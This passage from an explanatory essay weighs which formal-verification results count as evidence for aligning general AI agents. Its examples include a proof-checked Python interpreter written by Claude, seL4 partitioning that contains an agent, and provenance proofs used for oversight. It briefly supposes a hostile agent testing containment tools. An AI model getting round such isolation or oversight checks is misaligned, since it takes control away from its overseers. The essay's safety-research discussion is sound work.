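AI can also help compare a model with the thing it describes. In one part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and the standard one. According to OpenNET, the results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the remaining differences were known special cases. This works because anyone can run Python millions of times. Easier proofs help much less with models of a heatwave or a negotiation with a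 supplier, which nobody can rerun.

### Which results are evidence of transfer

A researcher can judge whether a method might transfer by asking whether the result would still hold if a general agent replaced the narrow controller, and whether it depended on a model or specification that nobody has for general agents.

Some existing results should raise an alignment researcher's estimate:

- The seL4 kernel kept hackers with administrator rights away from an aircraft's flight controls. Its proof covers whatever runs inside a partition, including an AI agent, as long as the hardware and configuration are sound.
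- The bound that Solko-Breslin and colleagues developed for confidential files doesn't depend on which agent uses the tools, but it should raise the estimate only slightly until someone tests those tools against a hostile agent.
- FlashProve works on a general-purpose language model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It proves which model produced a reply, which is useful for oversight but isn't evidence that anyone can prove how the model will behave.
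- Newer models find more bugs without a stated rule. Working out unstated rules is a large part of specifying what a general agent should do.

Three other kinds of result would raise the estimate much further. One is a measurement showing that a model of an open-ended agent's surroundings has a small enough error per step to give a useful bound over a whole task. Another is a set of formal rules, for a job like the office assistant's, that independent reviewers find faithful to what the company wanted. The third is a proof about a large network's behaviour on every input of some broad kind, using a method for which the computation needed grows slowly with the network's size.

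Many impressive results should leave the estimate roughly where it was:

- A machine-checked proof of a famous theorem shows how well AI can prove a statement that people have already written down.
- No-crash proofs for another thousand libraries would make computers more secure, but they wouldn't limit what an agent does with those libraries.
- A closed-loop proof for a controller with ten times as many neurons is progress in verifying networks. If engineers supplied the MDP, it isn't progress in modelling an agent's surroundings.
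- A higher share of AI-written formal statements that compile may mean very little. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.
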